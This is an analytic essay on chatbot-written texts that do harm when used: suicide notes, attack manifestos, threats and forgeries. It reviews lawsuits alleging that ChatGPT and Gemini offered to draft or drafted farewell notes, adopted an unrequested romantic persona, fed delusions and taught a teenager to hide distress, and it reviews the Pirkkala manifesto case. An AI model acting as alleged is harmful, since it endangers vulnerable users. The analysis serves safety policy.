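# When the text a user asks an AI to write is itself the harm

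## Text that informs and text that acts

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions, and they also write letters, reports, speeches and forms for people to use. The best-known fear about them is that an answer might help someone do harm, for example by explaining how to make a weapon. But text that a chatbot writes for someone can also do harm when that person uses it, even if it contains no dangerous facts. Someone might ask for a farewell letter before a suicide, a manifesto to publish before an attack, a threat to send to a former partner, or a payslip from a job that never existed.

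Hazardous information means facts or instructions that would help someone do harm. A harmful artifact is a text that does harm by being written and used, regardless of what it teaches the reader. It is an open question how well safeguards designed for hazardous information work against harmful artifacts.

Writing on request is a large part of what people use chatbots for. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a 2025 analysis of 1.5 million conversations, classifies 49% of messages as "Asking" and 40% as "Doing", which includes drafting, planning and programming. The remaining 11%, "Expressing", is mostly personal reflection and play. The classifier prompt in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) defines Asking as seeking information or advice, and Doing as requesting an output that the model mostly creates, such as an email. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella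 (2026) applied the same scheme to 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Health and how-to queries leaned toward Asking, while résumé drafting, content writing and translation leaned strongly toward Doing. Office use may lean further toward Doing. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, attributes almost a quarter of all use to editing text and only about 10% to general information questions.

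These figures suggest that a search engine is a poor model for a chatbot's risks, though they don't measure how often people ask for a threat or a forgery. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that search supports essentially one kind of use, in which someone sends a query and reads the answer. The form of a request also doesn't determine which kind of danger it carries. For example, "Write me a guide to picking locks" is a request for a finished text, but the user receives information.

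### What an information hazard leaves out

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk from "the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information" that may cause harm directly or "enable some agent to cause harm". His examples include the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and just the idea of using fission to make a bomb. OpenAI's Model Spec uses a similar term and restricts "informational hazards", according to thezvi's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

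Bostrom's definition covers only true information, and he says the paper will not discuss harm from false information. A forged payslip is false, so it falls outside the definition. The fraud works only because the landlord who accepts the payslip is mistaken about the tenant's income.

A farewell letter is a more delicate case because every word of it may be true. It tells the family that the user means to die, and perhaps why. But it gives nobody a new means of doing harm, and it teaches the user nothing, because the user supplied its facts. If a relative finds the letter early enough, that information may even save the user's life.

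In a footnote, Bostrom excludes harm that utterances do "via their performative functions" from his definition of an information hazard. His example is a dictator who orders an invasion. The order conveys information and obviously causes a great deal of harm, but Bostrom doesn't count it as an information hazard. A threat falls under the same exclusion because it also does harm through its performative function.

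The distinction between text that informs and text that acts is not perfectly sharp, though. Bostrom's typology also includes template hazards, where someone finds a bad model to copy, and evocation hazards, where a vivid description evokes states of mind that a dry one would not. A manifesto could pose both. The typology therefore covers some harmful artifacts, even though the examples most people associate with it, sequences and blueprints, are not of that kind.

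### What a resignation letter does

Bostrom's footnote cites J. L. Austin, the Oxford philosopher whose lectures *How to Do Things with Words* appeared in 1962. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012) explains Austin's best-known idea, that a speaker performs several acts at once. The locutionary act is saying something with a certain content. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying it, such as warning or promising. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying it.

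A club treasurer writes to the committee, "I resign as treasurer from March 1." The sentence means that the writer gives up the post on that date, and by sending it, the writer resigns. As a result, the committee starts looking for a new treasurer, a friend on the committee is hurt, and the writer feels relieved. Readers of the letter also learn that there is a vacancy, but the treasurer wrote it in order to resign.

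A resignation letter has no effect if it stays in a drawer. Some acts also need a response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of a bet, which fails unless somebody accepts it. But the speaker doesn't have to be sincere, since a promise is still a promise even if the speaker doesn't intend to keep it. By the same reasoning, a threat that the sender would never carry out is still a threat, and it still frightens the person who opens it.

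Austin also counted effects on the speaker among the consequences of an utterance, which is the part of his account most relevant to farewell letters. Strictly, a draft is not yet an utterance to anyone, but writing it can affect the writer before it is sent. A person who spends an evening finding the right words for a resignation may well turn a half-made decision into a firm one.

"You'll be more punctual in the future" could be a prediction, a command or a threat. Austin called this aspect of an utterance its force, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example to show that the words alone may not determine it. A chatbot has only the request and the earlier conversation to go on. The user supplies the force later, by sending the threat to someone or by putting it in a crime novel. Hazardous information poses little or no such problem, because a working recipe for a nerve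 agent still works if it appears in a novel.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones. A model that writes a persuasive essay on request is not lying, because both sides know that the essay does not state the model's own view. It seems to follow that a model that drafts a threat has not threatened anybody. This distinction settles whether the model is being dishonest, but not whether the text is harmful. The constitution lists "artifacts (such as essays, code, or summaries)" alongside actions and statements as things that Claude should not produce when they are harmful.

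The same document treats harm that a model does directly as generally worse than harm it facilitates through someone else's free choice, and compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. A drafted threat fits neither case well, because the user decides whether to send it but the model has written the text that does the harm. A closer comparison might be a locksmith who cuts a key to a particular house for a stranger who asks for one.

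### Two questions to ask of a text

Bostrom and Austin, taken together, suggest testing a text by asking what a reader would learn from it and what it does once someone uses it.

| Text | What would a reader learn? | What does it do in use? | When can harm arise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb recipe | How to build a bomb | Very little, until a reader follows it | Any time after a capable reader has it; publishing adds readers |
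| Farewell letter | Nothing that helps anyone do harm | Says goodbye, and may settle the writer's decision | In composing and finishing; for the family, on delivery |
| Manifesto | The writer's grievances and beliefs | Justifies an attack and invites imitation | Mainly in publishing; in composing, if it hardens the plan |
| Threat | What the sender wants or says will happen | Frightens or coerces | In sending, once it reaches the target |
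| Forged payslip | Nothing true about the holder's pay | Passes for proof of income | In sending, when a lender or landlord relies on it |
| Manifesto with instructions | The grievances, and how to repeat the attack | Everything a manifesto does | In publishing, and again whenever a reader follows the instructions |

The farewell letter differs from the threat and the payslip because the danger can come before anyone but the writer has read it. A safeguard that acts only once a text reaches a victim would miss it. The threat and the payslip do no harm until they are sent, but once the text is finished, the user can copy it and close the window, and the company that runs the chatbot may never learn what happened to it. The company therefore has its best chance to act while the user is still asking for the text.

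The manifesto with instructions calls for separate decisions about the instructions and the rest of the text. If the model leaves out only the instructions, the hazardous information is gone, but the text can still do everything an ordinary manifesto does. A reviewer who asks only what a reader would learn will approve this shortened version. The two parts also reinforce each other, since the notoriety of an attack can bring readers to instructions that few people would have looked for.

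### Measuring what the help adds

A text can be harmful even if the chatbot's help didn't make much difference. That difference is called uplift, meaning what a person can do with a system's help minus what they could have done without it.

*Uplift = harm with the model's text − harm with the text the person would have had anyway*

The second term is rarely zero. Without a chatbot, the person might write the letter alone, adapt a sample from the web or give up, and the answer differs in each case.

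There is no settled definition in the field. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several and finds that they conflict. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK AI Safety Institute has in mind bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI, on the rare occasions when it uses the word, means changes between one model version and the next. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, are closest to the sense used here. They want to know how much a model adds to a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow, so their comparison group gets web search and other ordinary resources. They then divide where the formula above subtracts:

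*U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without it*

A score of 1 means no help and a score of 5 means a fivefold gain. If people could not do the task at all without AI, the score goes to infinity, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a reason for the closest scrutiny.

This works well for a task that beginners fail. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for instance, recommends measuring success at several key points along a laboratory protocol, so that researchers can see where the AI helped. A farewell letter has no such points. Nearly every literate person can write one, so a trial that scored the letters would probably put the ratio close to 1. The score would not measure whether the writer was safer or less safe afterward.

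The same difficulty affects a common defense of chatbots, that whatever they said was freely available anyway. For many facts this is fair. Anthropic lists the counterfactual impact of a reply among the things that should affect how heavily a possible harm weighs, and its example is a request for freely available information. The melting point of a metal is the same in a chatbot's reply as in a library book, so the subtraction leaves little except convenience. (Even here Bostrom has a reservation: repeating a public idea can make it more salient to someone who is choosing among many ways to do harm.)

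The defense that the material is freely available is weaker for a letter, because even though sample letters are easy to find, one that names particular people and describes a particular grievance doesn't exist until somebody writes it. Help with the writing can affect the sender's resolve, the quality of the text, how quickly it is produced, and the number of copies or variants. Someone who would send three threatening letters before losing interest might send sixty with a chatbot's help. If the chatbot's letters are exactly as frightening as the sender's own, the uplift per letter is zero, but the total uplift is still fifty-seven more frightening letters.

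A farewell letter puts one person at risk, and the quality of its prose hardly affects that risk. Helping with the letter might make the writer more likely to attempt suicide, by carrying them past a point where they would have stopped. A reply that turned the conversation toward their distress might make an attempt less likely, and the expected harm would then be lower than if they had never asked the AI.

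There is a good case that for most of these texts the uplift is small. Anyone can write a threat in a single line, and clumsy spelling does not make it less frightening. People wrote farewell letters and manifestos for centuries without software. If the person would have produced much the same text alone, refusing prevents nothing, and it denies help to novelists and to dying parents who want to say goodbye to a child. Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful reply as automatically safe. The claim about resolve is also very hard to test. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that researchers must use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and it is hard to imagine one for this task.

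This objection seems about right for a single short threat, where the words are easy to write and the sender's intention is what matters most. It is much weaker for the payslip. A convincing forgery needs the right layout, plausible deductions and figures that add up, and many people could not manage that alone, so the ordinary argument about uplift applies even though nobody learns anything. For the farewell letter, the objection shows that the model's skill with prose doesn't matter, but not that the letter has no effect on the writer's resolve. Because the outcome is irreversible, even a small effect would matter.

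### The layers of safeguard

Companies try to prevent both kinds of harm with several layers of safeguards. A usage policy is the company's published rules on what customers may use its AI for. A behavior specification is its published account of how the model should respond. Examples are Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior. Training is meant to make the model follow the specification but does so imperfectly, and the web page for Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* warns that Claude may not always live up to the document. A safety classifier is a separate model that labels prompts or replies as belonging to listed kinds of harm. Employees can also review an account and decide whether to restrict or close it. A classifier's label for a single exchange is based on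 little besides the words, but a reviewer may be able to see weeks of earlier conversations, which would often help distinguish a novelist from a stalker.

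## Farewell letters and suicide

Since August 2025, several families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides, and one planned suicide, that followed long conversations with a chatbot. Most of the claims concern emotional dependence and information about methods. But four of the lawsuits also involve a text: a note that a chatbot offered to draft, a note that it composed, a children's book that it rewrote, and a funeral plan that it helped with. Nearly all the detail comes from the families' side, and their lawyers choose which messages to quote, so it is allegation and not established fact. (In the United States, anyone in crisis can call or text 988.)

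### An offer to write the first draft

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him for months, and much of their case is about this hazardous information. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their law firm, Edelson PC, also describes an exchange about a suicide note. Five days before his death, Adam told ChatGPT that he didn't want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT allegedly replied that this did not mean he owed them survival, and offered to write the first draft of his note.

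Press accounts differ on whether ChatGPT helped write the draft or only offered to. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Encouraged Suicidal Teen Not To Seek Help, Lawsuit Claims* reports that the parents allege it helped Adam write the draft. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025) and Carrier Management (2025) both describe only an offer, which matches the lawyers' own summary of the exchange. An offer is the safer reading, but it is still a serious allegation because, on this account, Adam had not asked for a letter. He had mentioned a worry about his parents, and ChatGPT responded as though his death were already decided and he only had to explain it.

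OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to TechSpot, the company's answer to the suit attributed the death to his "misuse" of the product and cited terms of service that prohibit users from asking for advice about self-harm. It also cited a clause in which users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth or factual information. In a blog post, OpenAI said that the parents had quoted selectively from the chat logs and that it had given the court more context.

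Both contract terms address the dangers of advice and facts, and neither fits the alleged offer very well. If Adam didn't ask for the letter, he can't have broken a rule against asking, and a farewell letter gives its writer no facts to rely on. The argument about context is a better defense. If the full logs show that ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to get help, the offer might look like one bad reply among many good ones, but it would still be a very bad reply to give someone in his position. Carrier Management reported that Jay Edelson, the family's attorney, called OpenAI's filing "disturbing" and objected that the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

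The parents also blame changes in OpenAI's instructions to its models. By their account, ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm when it launched in 2022. In May 2024 OpenAI told it to stay in such conversations and help users feel heard, without encouraging or enabling self-harm, and in February 2025 the company removed suicide from its list of disallowed content. Edelson PC adds that Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The timing alone proves little, because a teenager in growing distress might have written more under any rules. But under the instructions as the parents describe them, a model that has to keep a suicidal user talking without enabling self-harm could easily treat help with a farewell letter as a form of listening, since the letter contains no method.

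After the parents sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive alerts if it determines a teenager may be in distress. In November 2026, OpenAI still faced this and other wrongful-death lawsuits, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026).

### A letter as the answer to doubt

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, started using Google's Gemini in August 2025 for ordinary tasks such as writing help. He died by suicide on October 2. His father, Joel Gavalas, sued Google in federal court in San Jose, California, in March 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026), the father alleges that Gemini took on a persona his son had never requested, called him its husband, sent him on armed missions near Miami's airport, and finally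 told him he could leave his body behind to join it. Jonathan wavered several times and worried about what his death would do to his family. The lawsuit claims that Gemini told him to write goodbye letters and record farewell videos.

Besides suggesting the letters, Gemini seems to have drafted a suicide note. Fortune (2026) refers to a draft by Gemini that describes Jonathan's death as a way for him to be with his AI "wife".

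In both this case and Adam Raine's, the letter allegedly came up when the user was worried about his family. That worry may be one of the main things keeping a suicidal person alive. Writing a letter can let him feel that he has dealt with the problem, even though it can't protect his family from the loss. If that is what happened, the letter did harm by removing a reason to hesitate, and it could have done so even if it was badly written and nobody ever read it. This danger is more specific than the risk that writing strengthens a person's resolve, and a model could look for it. When someone gives a reason for staying alive, the model should not help them write something that makes that reason seem resolved.

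The facts in a farewell letter normally come from the user, but the central claim in the Gavalas draft, that death would unite him with a conscious machine, allegedly came out of his conversations with Gemini. In a letter to his family, he would have been presenting that claim in his own voice, and people probably find it harder to give up a delusion after explaining it to their parents.

Google's spokesperson said Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The company also says it designed Gemini not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm. The hotline referrals don't contradict the allegation about the note, because a chatbot can give a hotline number in one reply and draft a farewell note in another. A company that checked only for the hotline number would count the conversation as a success.

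Google has since changed Gemini to direct users to a support hotline when a conversation suggests a possible crisis, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*. This may well help people who are willing to call. The change leaves open how Gemini should respond if a user ignores the hotline and still asks for a farewell letter.

### A children's book for an adult reader

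Austin Gordon died in October 2025 at the age of 40. His former partner, Megan Jones, told his story to the journalist Samantha Cole. According to *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026), he began using ChatGPT in early 2023, mainly to write silly stories and work out inside jokes with Jones. His mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI in January 2026. She alleges that by late 2024 he and the chatbot had nicknames for each other, and that OpenAI designed the product's flattery, human manner and memory to deepen intimacy.

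Gordon left Jones a letter just before he died, but his mother's lawsuit is relevant here because of a different text. ChatGPT allegedly turned one of his favorite children's books into a text that romanticized death.

Gordon was the only recipient of that text. It didn't say goodbye to anyone, and any harm would have come as soon as he read it. It comes closest to one of Bostrom's evocation hazards, since the harm would lie in the mood it created. A rewritten version of a familiar childhood book can attach some of the original's comfort to the idea of dying.

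A safeguard designed to detect suicide notes would probably miss a text like this. People often rework children's stories with chatbots, and silly stories were among the first things Gordon asked ChatGPT for. Banning tender writing about death would be wrong, because many good poems present death as rest and some gentle picture books help children grieve. If the allegation is right, the text was dangerous because a man in serious distress was asking for it, and a safeguard could have detected that only from his other messages.

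### The document titled "Funeral"

The lawsuit that describes the writing of a farewell letter in the most detail is also the one in which the person survived. On November 2, 2026, a North Carolina couple sued Google in a California state court on behalf of their 13-year-old daughter, called Emma in the court papers. Her school had blocked ChatGPT and the Gemini app, BNN Bloomberg reported, but she could still use Google Search on her school-issued Chromebook. Google Search includes AI Mode, a chatbot-like feature that runs on Gemini.

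Emma was a straight-A student, a musician and a Girl Scout, and her parents say she had no history of mental illness. According to Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), they allege that she began using AI Mode heavily in December 2025 and was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it by March. Deccan Chronicle's *Google AI in School Triggered Teen’s Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (2026) recounts that many of the messages described anxiety, depression and methods of suicide. Her parents say Gemini convinced her that she had major psychological disorders, gave her information about suicide methods when she asked, and taught her how to hide her distress from her family and friends.

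She also searched for what a suicide note is and told the AI that she was planning her own funeral, according to Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026), which reproduces a New York Times report. She was requesting information that is in any dictionary, but the search was alarming because of who she was and what she had already told the same system.

On February 13, Emma started a Google document titled "Funeral". Her parents allege that she kept working on it over the next month with Gemini's help. On March 17 the school's monitoring software flagged the document and sent a crisis alert, and the school warned her parents that she was in imminent danger. Her mother, who was away from home, logged into the school account and saw Emma writing a farewell letter. Her father intervened. Her parents took her for an emergency psychiatric evaluation, and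 she now goes to therapy every week.

The parents allege that Gemini helped with the "Funeral" document. Press accounts of the lawsuit do not attribute the wording of the farewell letter to Gemini. The parents' other main complaint is that Google's products never issued any alert, and they say they didn't know their daughter had access to Gemini. They are suing for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and fraudulent concealment, among other claims, and also rely on California's law on companion chatbots. The case has since moved to federal court, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

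Google spokesperson Jose Castaneda told the news agency AFP that the company was reviewing the claims and took them very seriously. Google also argues that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and attempts to bypass them. Andrew Liddell, one of the family's attorneys, replied that Emma had been able to keep going back "over and over and over again", so the safeguards were obviously insufficient. The same week, Google announced it would disable its AI tools for students by default, but BNN Bloomberg noted that this did not cover the AI features in search. A Google executive told The New York Times that the company still couldn't let schools turn off AI in search altogether, because the two are "deeply integrated".

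A refusal from Gemini alone might not have protected Emma. The adults stepped in because of the document, which school software could scan and her mother could open. If a refusal had led her to plan on paper or in her head, perhaps nobody would have noticed in time. A safeguard against bomb recipes succeeds if the recipe is never written, but a farewell letter can be the best warning anyone gets, and a safeguard that only suppresses the letter takes that warning away.

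The school's software, however, did not raise the alarm until 32 days after Emma started the document, and a title like "Funeral" is weak evidence, since a child might use it for a reading at a grandparent's service. AI Mode had much stronger evidence, because Emma had told it outright what she was planning, but it apparently had no way to tell a person who could help.

Alerts have drawbacks too. Some teenagers will confide less in a system they know may report them, and an adult at home who receives the alert may be part of the problem. Alerts also do nothing for someone like Jonathan Gavalas, an adult whose account no school was monitoring. Still, when a 13-year-old says she is planning her own funeral, the case for telling an adult seems overwhelming.

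### Tests and estimates

Lawsuits describe people in real danger, but outsiders can't usually read the full logs. In a test, researchers control the conversation and don't have to rely on excerpts chosen for a lawsuit. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online harms, reported that researchers posing as 13-year-olds had obtained farewell letters from ChatGPT. This shows that ChatGPT's safeguards at the time could fail to stop it from giving a finished letter to an apparent child. However, because the researchers were looking for harmful replies, their test can't show how often real teenagers ask for such letters. It is also weak evidence about the models that people use in late 2026.

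Emma's parents cite a more recent test by KORA, an independent research collaboration. They say KORA found that Gemini 3 Flash, which Google released in December 2025, scored 33% lower on safety than its predecessor and handled teenagers' mental health issues appropriately only 7% of the time. Bot Mutiny had not verified the 7% figure, and even if accurate, it covers mental health conversations in general. A model could respond well to a teenager who says she feels hopeless and still write a farewell letter when she asks for one, so a test would need to request the letter itself.

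OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, or 1,500 in every million, showed possible signs of suicidal planning, according to Intelligibberish's *Google Sued After Gemini Allegedly 'Coached' Man Into Fatal Delusion* (2026).

Figures this small are sensitive to mistakes. If a detection system wrongly flagged one in a thousand ordinary users, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.1%, two-thirds of OpenAI's figure. But a system that reads messages also can't count people who never mention their plans. The estimate covers all signs of planning, so far fewer people may ask for help with a letter. Even if only one in a hundred of them did, that would be 15 in every million of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

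### What a note means to a clinician

Clinicians treat a suicide note mainly as a sign of how far a person's planning has gone. The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard set of interview questions for assessing risk, separates suicidal thoughts from suicidal behavior. Behavior includes preparatory acts, such as writing a suicide note or giving away possessions, which go beyond thinking or talking about an attempt. By this standard, a person who drafts a note with a chatbot has arguably moved from thought to behavior, even if they have never asked about a method.

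Most people who die by suicide do not leave a note, so the absence of one is much less informative than its presence. A safeguard that detected only farewell letters would miss most of the people in danger.

It is much harder to tell whether writing a note also increases the danger. People who write notes are already more likely to be close to an attempt, so comparing them with people who don't would show a strong link between notes and attempts even if the writing had no effect. An experiment that asked some suicidal people to write a note and others not to would be unethical.

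Writing a farewell letter could raise or lower the risk of suicide. Finishing it might make the decision feel final, or settle a worry that was holding the person back. But writing also takes time, and many suicidal crises pass. Someone trying to explain their death to a younger brother may find they can't, and stop.

Whether writing a suicide note adds to the risk or only signals it, a chatbot should respond to the person's state of mind before it does anything about the letter. If the note is only a signal, a chatbot that drafts it and moves on has ignored a very clear warning, and so has one that refuses in a single line and drops the subject. If writing the note does add to the risk, drafting it is also harmful in itself, and offering to draft it unasked is worse.

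Using a chatbot may also change the effect of writing the letter. A person who writes alone has to work out every sentence, which gives them time to reconsider, while a chatbot can produce a finished letter in seconds. If the slow work of writing protects some people, using a chatbot removes that protection but still leaves them feeling that they have finished. This is speculative, but it would be a form of uplift even though almost anyone could write the letter without help.

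### Goodbyes that are not suicide notes

Many farewell letters have nothing to do with suicide. A mother with terminal cancer may want to leave letters for her daughter to open on birthdays she won't live to see. She may be exhausted, or may never have been much of a writer, and a chatbot could help her finish them in time. If it gave her a hotline number instead, it would hurt her when she has little energy to argue and little time left to write.

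Therapists use letters as well. A grieving client might write to someone who has died, and a client who has left a violent marriage might write a farewell she never intends to send. Novelists and screenwriters need farewell letters for their characters, and a teacher might want help discussing one in a play. A rule that blocked every farewell letter would fail all these people, and the company might not find out because many of them would never complain.

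These groups also overlap with the people at risk. Someone with a terminal illness may be thinking about suicide, and so may a novelist. In countries that allow assisted dying, a person may be writing before a planned, lawful death. So an AI can't tell from the kind of letter whether the writer is in danger.

The innocent cases are a strong argument against a blanket ban, but they do not excuse the replies in the lawsuits. According to their families, Adam Raine had talked about suicide for months, Jonathan Gavalas had talked through his doubts about dying, and Emma had said she was planning her funeral. Anyone who had read those earlier messages could have distinguished these users from a dying parent or a screenwriter.

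A request for a goodbye letter is difficult to judge when it is a new user's first message. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people make such a request and that 2% of them, or 200, are planning suicide. A detection system that catches 90% of those 200 and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else would flag 180 people who are in danger and 980 who are not. Only about one in six of the people flagged would be at risk, and the system would miss 20 others who are.

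*Share of flagged users at risk = 180 ÷ (180 + 980) ≈ 16%*

If the model refused everyone the system flagged, it would turn away 980 people with good reasons for asking. Calling the police on them would be far worse. But a kind question about who the letter is for and how the writer is doing would take those 980 people a few seconds to answer, and it would give the other 180 a chance to say what is wrong. The model could reasonably ask all 10,000 people the same question, including the 20 whom the system missed.

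## Manifestos written before attacks

Attackers write manifestos for strangers and often send them to reporters first, whereas a suicide note usually goes to a few people who knew the writer. On May 20, 2025, a 16-year-old boy emailed a manifesto to the Finnish newspaper Iltalehti and then stabbed three 14-year-old girls at Vähäjärvi School in Pirkkala, southern Finland (Baumgartner, *AI at the Centre*, 2025). All three girls survived. The boy allegedly wrote the manifesto with ChatGPT's help, though the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that he used AI to prepare the attack.

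### What the boy used AI for

The manifesto was a single page of bullet points. Solea (2025), in *Prompted to Harm*, found it unusually brief, with little of the grievance and self-justification common in such documents. The boy gave the date, the place and his intended victims. He wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting", and he expected two to four years in prison. He called himself an atheist existentialist, said he neither had nor wanted friends, and listed his favorite games and films. About half the page dealt with the attack, including a ten-point checklist for the day. He also wrote that he had prepared for six months and used ChatGPT during that time.

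The claim about ChatGPT appears to come from the boy. According to MTV Uutiset, the officer leading the investigation told reporters that police had a "very strong assumption" that he wrote the published text. Even if he did, some of what it says may be false.

The district court later convicted him of three attempted murders. A psychiatric evaluation had found him not criminally responsible, so he received no sentence and went into involuntary treatment. According to Yle's *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder*, police said he had carried out hundreds of searches using AI before the attack, on topics including anatomy, mass killings, police procedures, concealing evidence, and manifestos. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1489* (2026) rightly lists these searches separately from the boy's own statement about ChatGPT. He may have searched about manifestos to learn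 how earlier attackers wrote theirs or what people usually put in one, and neither would show that a chatbot wrote any of his.

The claim that ChatGPT helped write the manifesto has been repeated but not confirmed. Solea calls it "plausible, though not confirmed" that ChatGPT structured the checklist and perhaps reworded other passages. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* still used the word "allegedly" in March 2026. The same month, Kaun (2026) wrote in *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks* that the boy "is said to have" developed the manifesto with ChatGPT. The chat logs could settle the question, but no tool can reliably identify from the text which passages a chatbot wrote. Solea suggests that even the existentialism may have come from the model, in which case anyone who studied the page for the boy's motives was partly studying ChatGPT's output.

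Help with planning an attack is easier to recognize. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports his claim that the accused gunman had asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busy. Those are requests for hazardous information, and the answers would matter just as much whether or not the accused wrote anything for the public.

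The checklist in the Pirkkala case is harder to classify. If ChatGPT put it in order, the boy may have learned nothing from it, since the intentions were his own, but it would have turned months of thinking about an attack into a sequence he could follow. A plan can also be a harmful text, one used by the person who asked for it. Baumgartner treats ChatGPT as a planning aid in this case and recommends, among other measures, restricting access to models that can generate weapons instructions. That restriction would not have applied to the checklist or the rest of the page.

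### What the document is for

Attackers write manifestos to announce an attack, justify it and become famous. The Pirkkala manifesto contained very little justification, but the boy clearly planned for publicity. He intended to post it online with a video of the stabbing, and MTV Uutiset reported the court's finding that he wanted to kill his victims and become famous for it. For an attacker with that aim, the text is part of the attack because newspapers can quote it and people can find it later.

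Writing a manifesto may also affect the writer. The boy noted that he had planned an attack before and had had doubts, but that he was more afraid of regretting doing nothing. As with the farewell letters, nobody can tell from the outside whether writing this down hardened his decision or only recorded it, but it is at least a bad time for a chatbot to help edit someone's bullet points.

A lone attacker hardly needs AI to write a manifesto. He needs only one text, and mostly needs other people to pay attention to it. A teenager can write one page of bullet points in an evening, and the man who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011 compiled some 1,500 pages without a chatbot. AI is more likely to help organized groups, which want large amounts of material in several languages. Baumgartner reports that an Islamic State media organization published a guide in English and Arabic to using AI for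 propaganda, and that a group linked to Al Qaeda announced workshops on the subject in February 2024.

### Manifestos as warning signs

Threat assessment is the work of judging whether a person who has alarmed others is moving toward violence. Threat assessors use the term "leakage" for when someone lets a third party know that they intend to harm a target. A 2018 FBI study of 63 active shooters in the United States found leakage in 56% of cases. It also found that about 30% of the shooters had prepared "legacy tokens", which are manifestos, videos and similar messages meant to claim credit and explain the motive.

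A manifesto that announces an attack is therefore a serious warning, but most attackers never write one. The study included only people who went on to shoot, so it can't show how many others write violent manifestos and hurt nobody. A chatbot company would need that number to know how much weight to give a draft.

These texts are also of limited value as warnings because attackers usually release them at the last minute, when a newspaper editor who opens the email can do little except call the police. A draft is much more useful, because if an attacker works on it with a chatbot for several weeks, the company has a chance to notice long before anyone else does. The company then has to decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI staff faced that decision over the account of the person who later carried out the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

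### The Christchurch document and its readers

On March 15, 2019, a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He sent out a long manifesto minutes before the attack, which he livestreamed. Within five months, gunmen in Poway, California, and El Paso, Texas, posted their own texts crediting him, and the El Paso gunman explicitly endorsed his manifesto. In May 2022, a gunman murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. He had copied long passages of the Christchurch manifesto into his own.

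The copying shows that attackers read the document closely and found it useful. It is much less certain that it made any of them attack. Their statements about influence come from texts they wrote for publicity, and naming a notorious predecessor is an easy way to get attention. The manifesto's influence is also hard to separate from that of the footage and the number of dead. The Buffalo gunman, who copied the most, wrote that the livestream was what had started him off. An unknown number of other people read the manifesto and did not attack anyone.

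Attackers also praise predecessors without much reference to what they wrote, so a later attacker may need only a name and a slogan. Baumgartner gives the example of Alek Minassian, who killed 11 people with a van in Toronto in 2018. Before the attack, he praised Elliot Rodger on Facebook. Rodger had killed six people in California four years earlier and left a long manifesto, but Minassian's post hailed Rodger and his "rebellion" rather than the manifesto.

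This makes it hard to say what a chatbot adds. Someone who wants a template can already copy one, as the Buffalo gunman did, so refusing to write a new one withholds less than it seems to. Bostrom's template hazard does apply here, but it comes mostly from texts that are already famous because people died. A new manifesto would probably find few readers without an attack. It becomes dangerous when its author goes on to carry out an attack, and at the time of writing only the author knows whether that will happen.

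### Laws against the text

New Zealand's chief censor, David Shanks, classified the Christchurch manifesto as objectionable eight days after the attack, which made it a crime to possess or distribute it. He distinguished it from hate speech that may be offensive but legal because, he said, its author had written it to inspire more murders. He also noted that it identified possible targets and referred to methods, so its power to persuade was not the only reason for the ban. Journalists and researchers could apply for an exemption.

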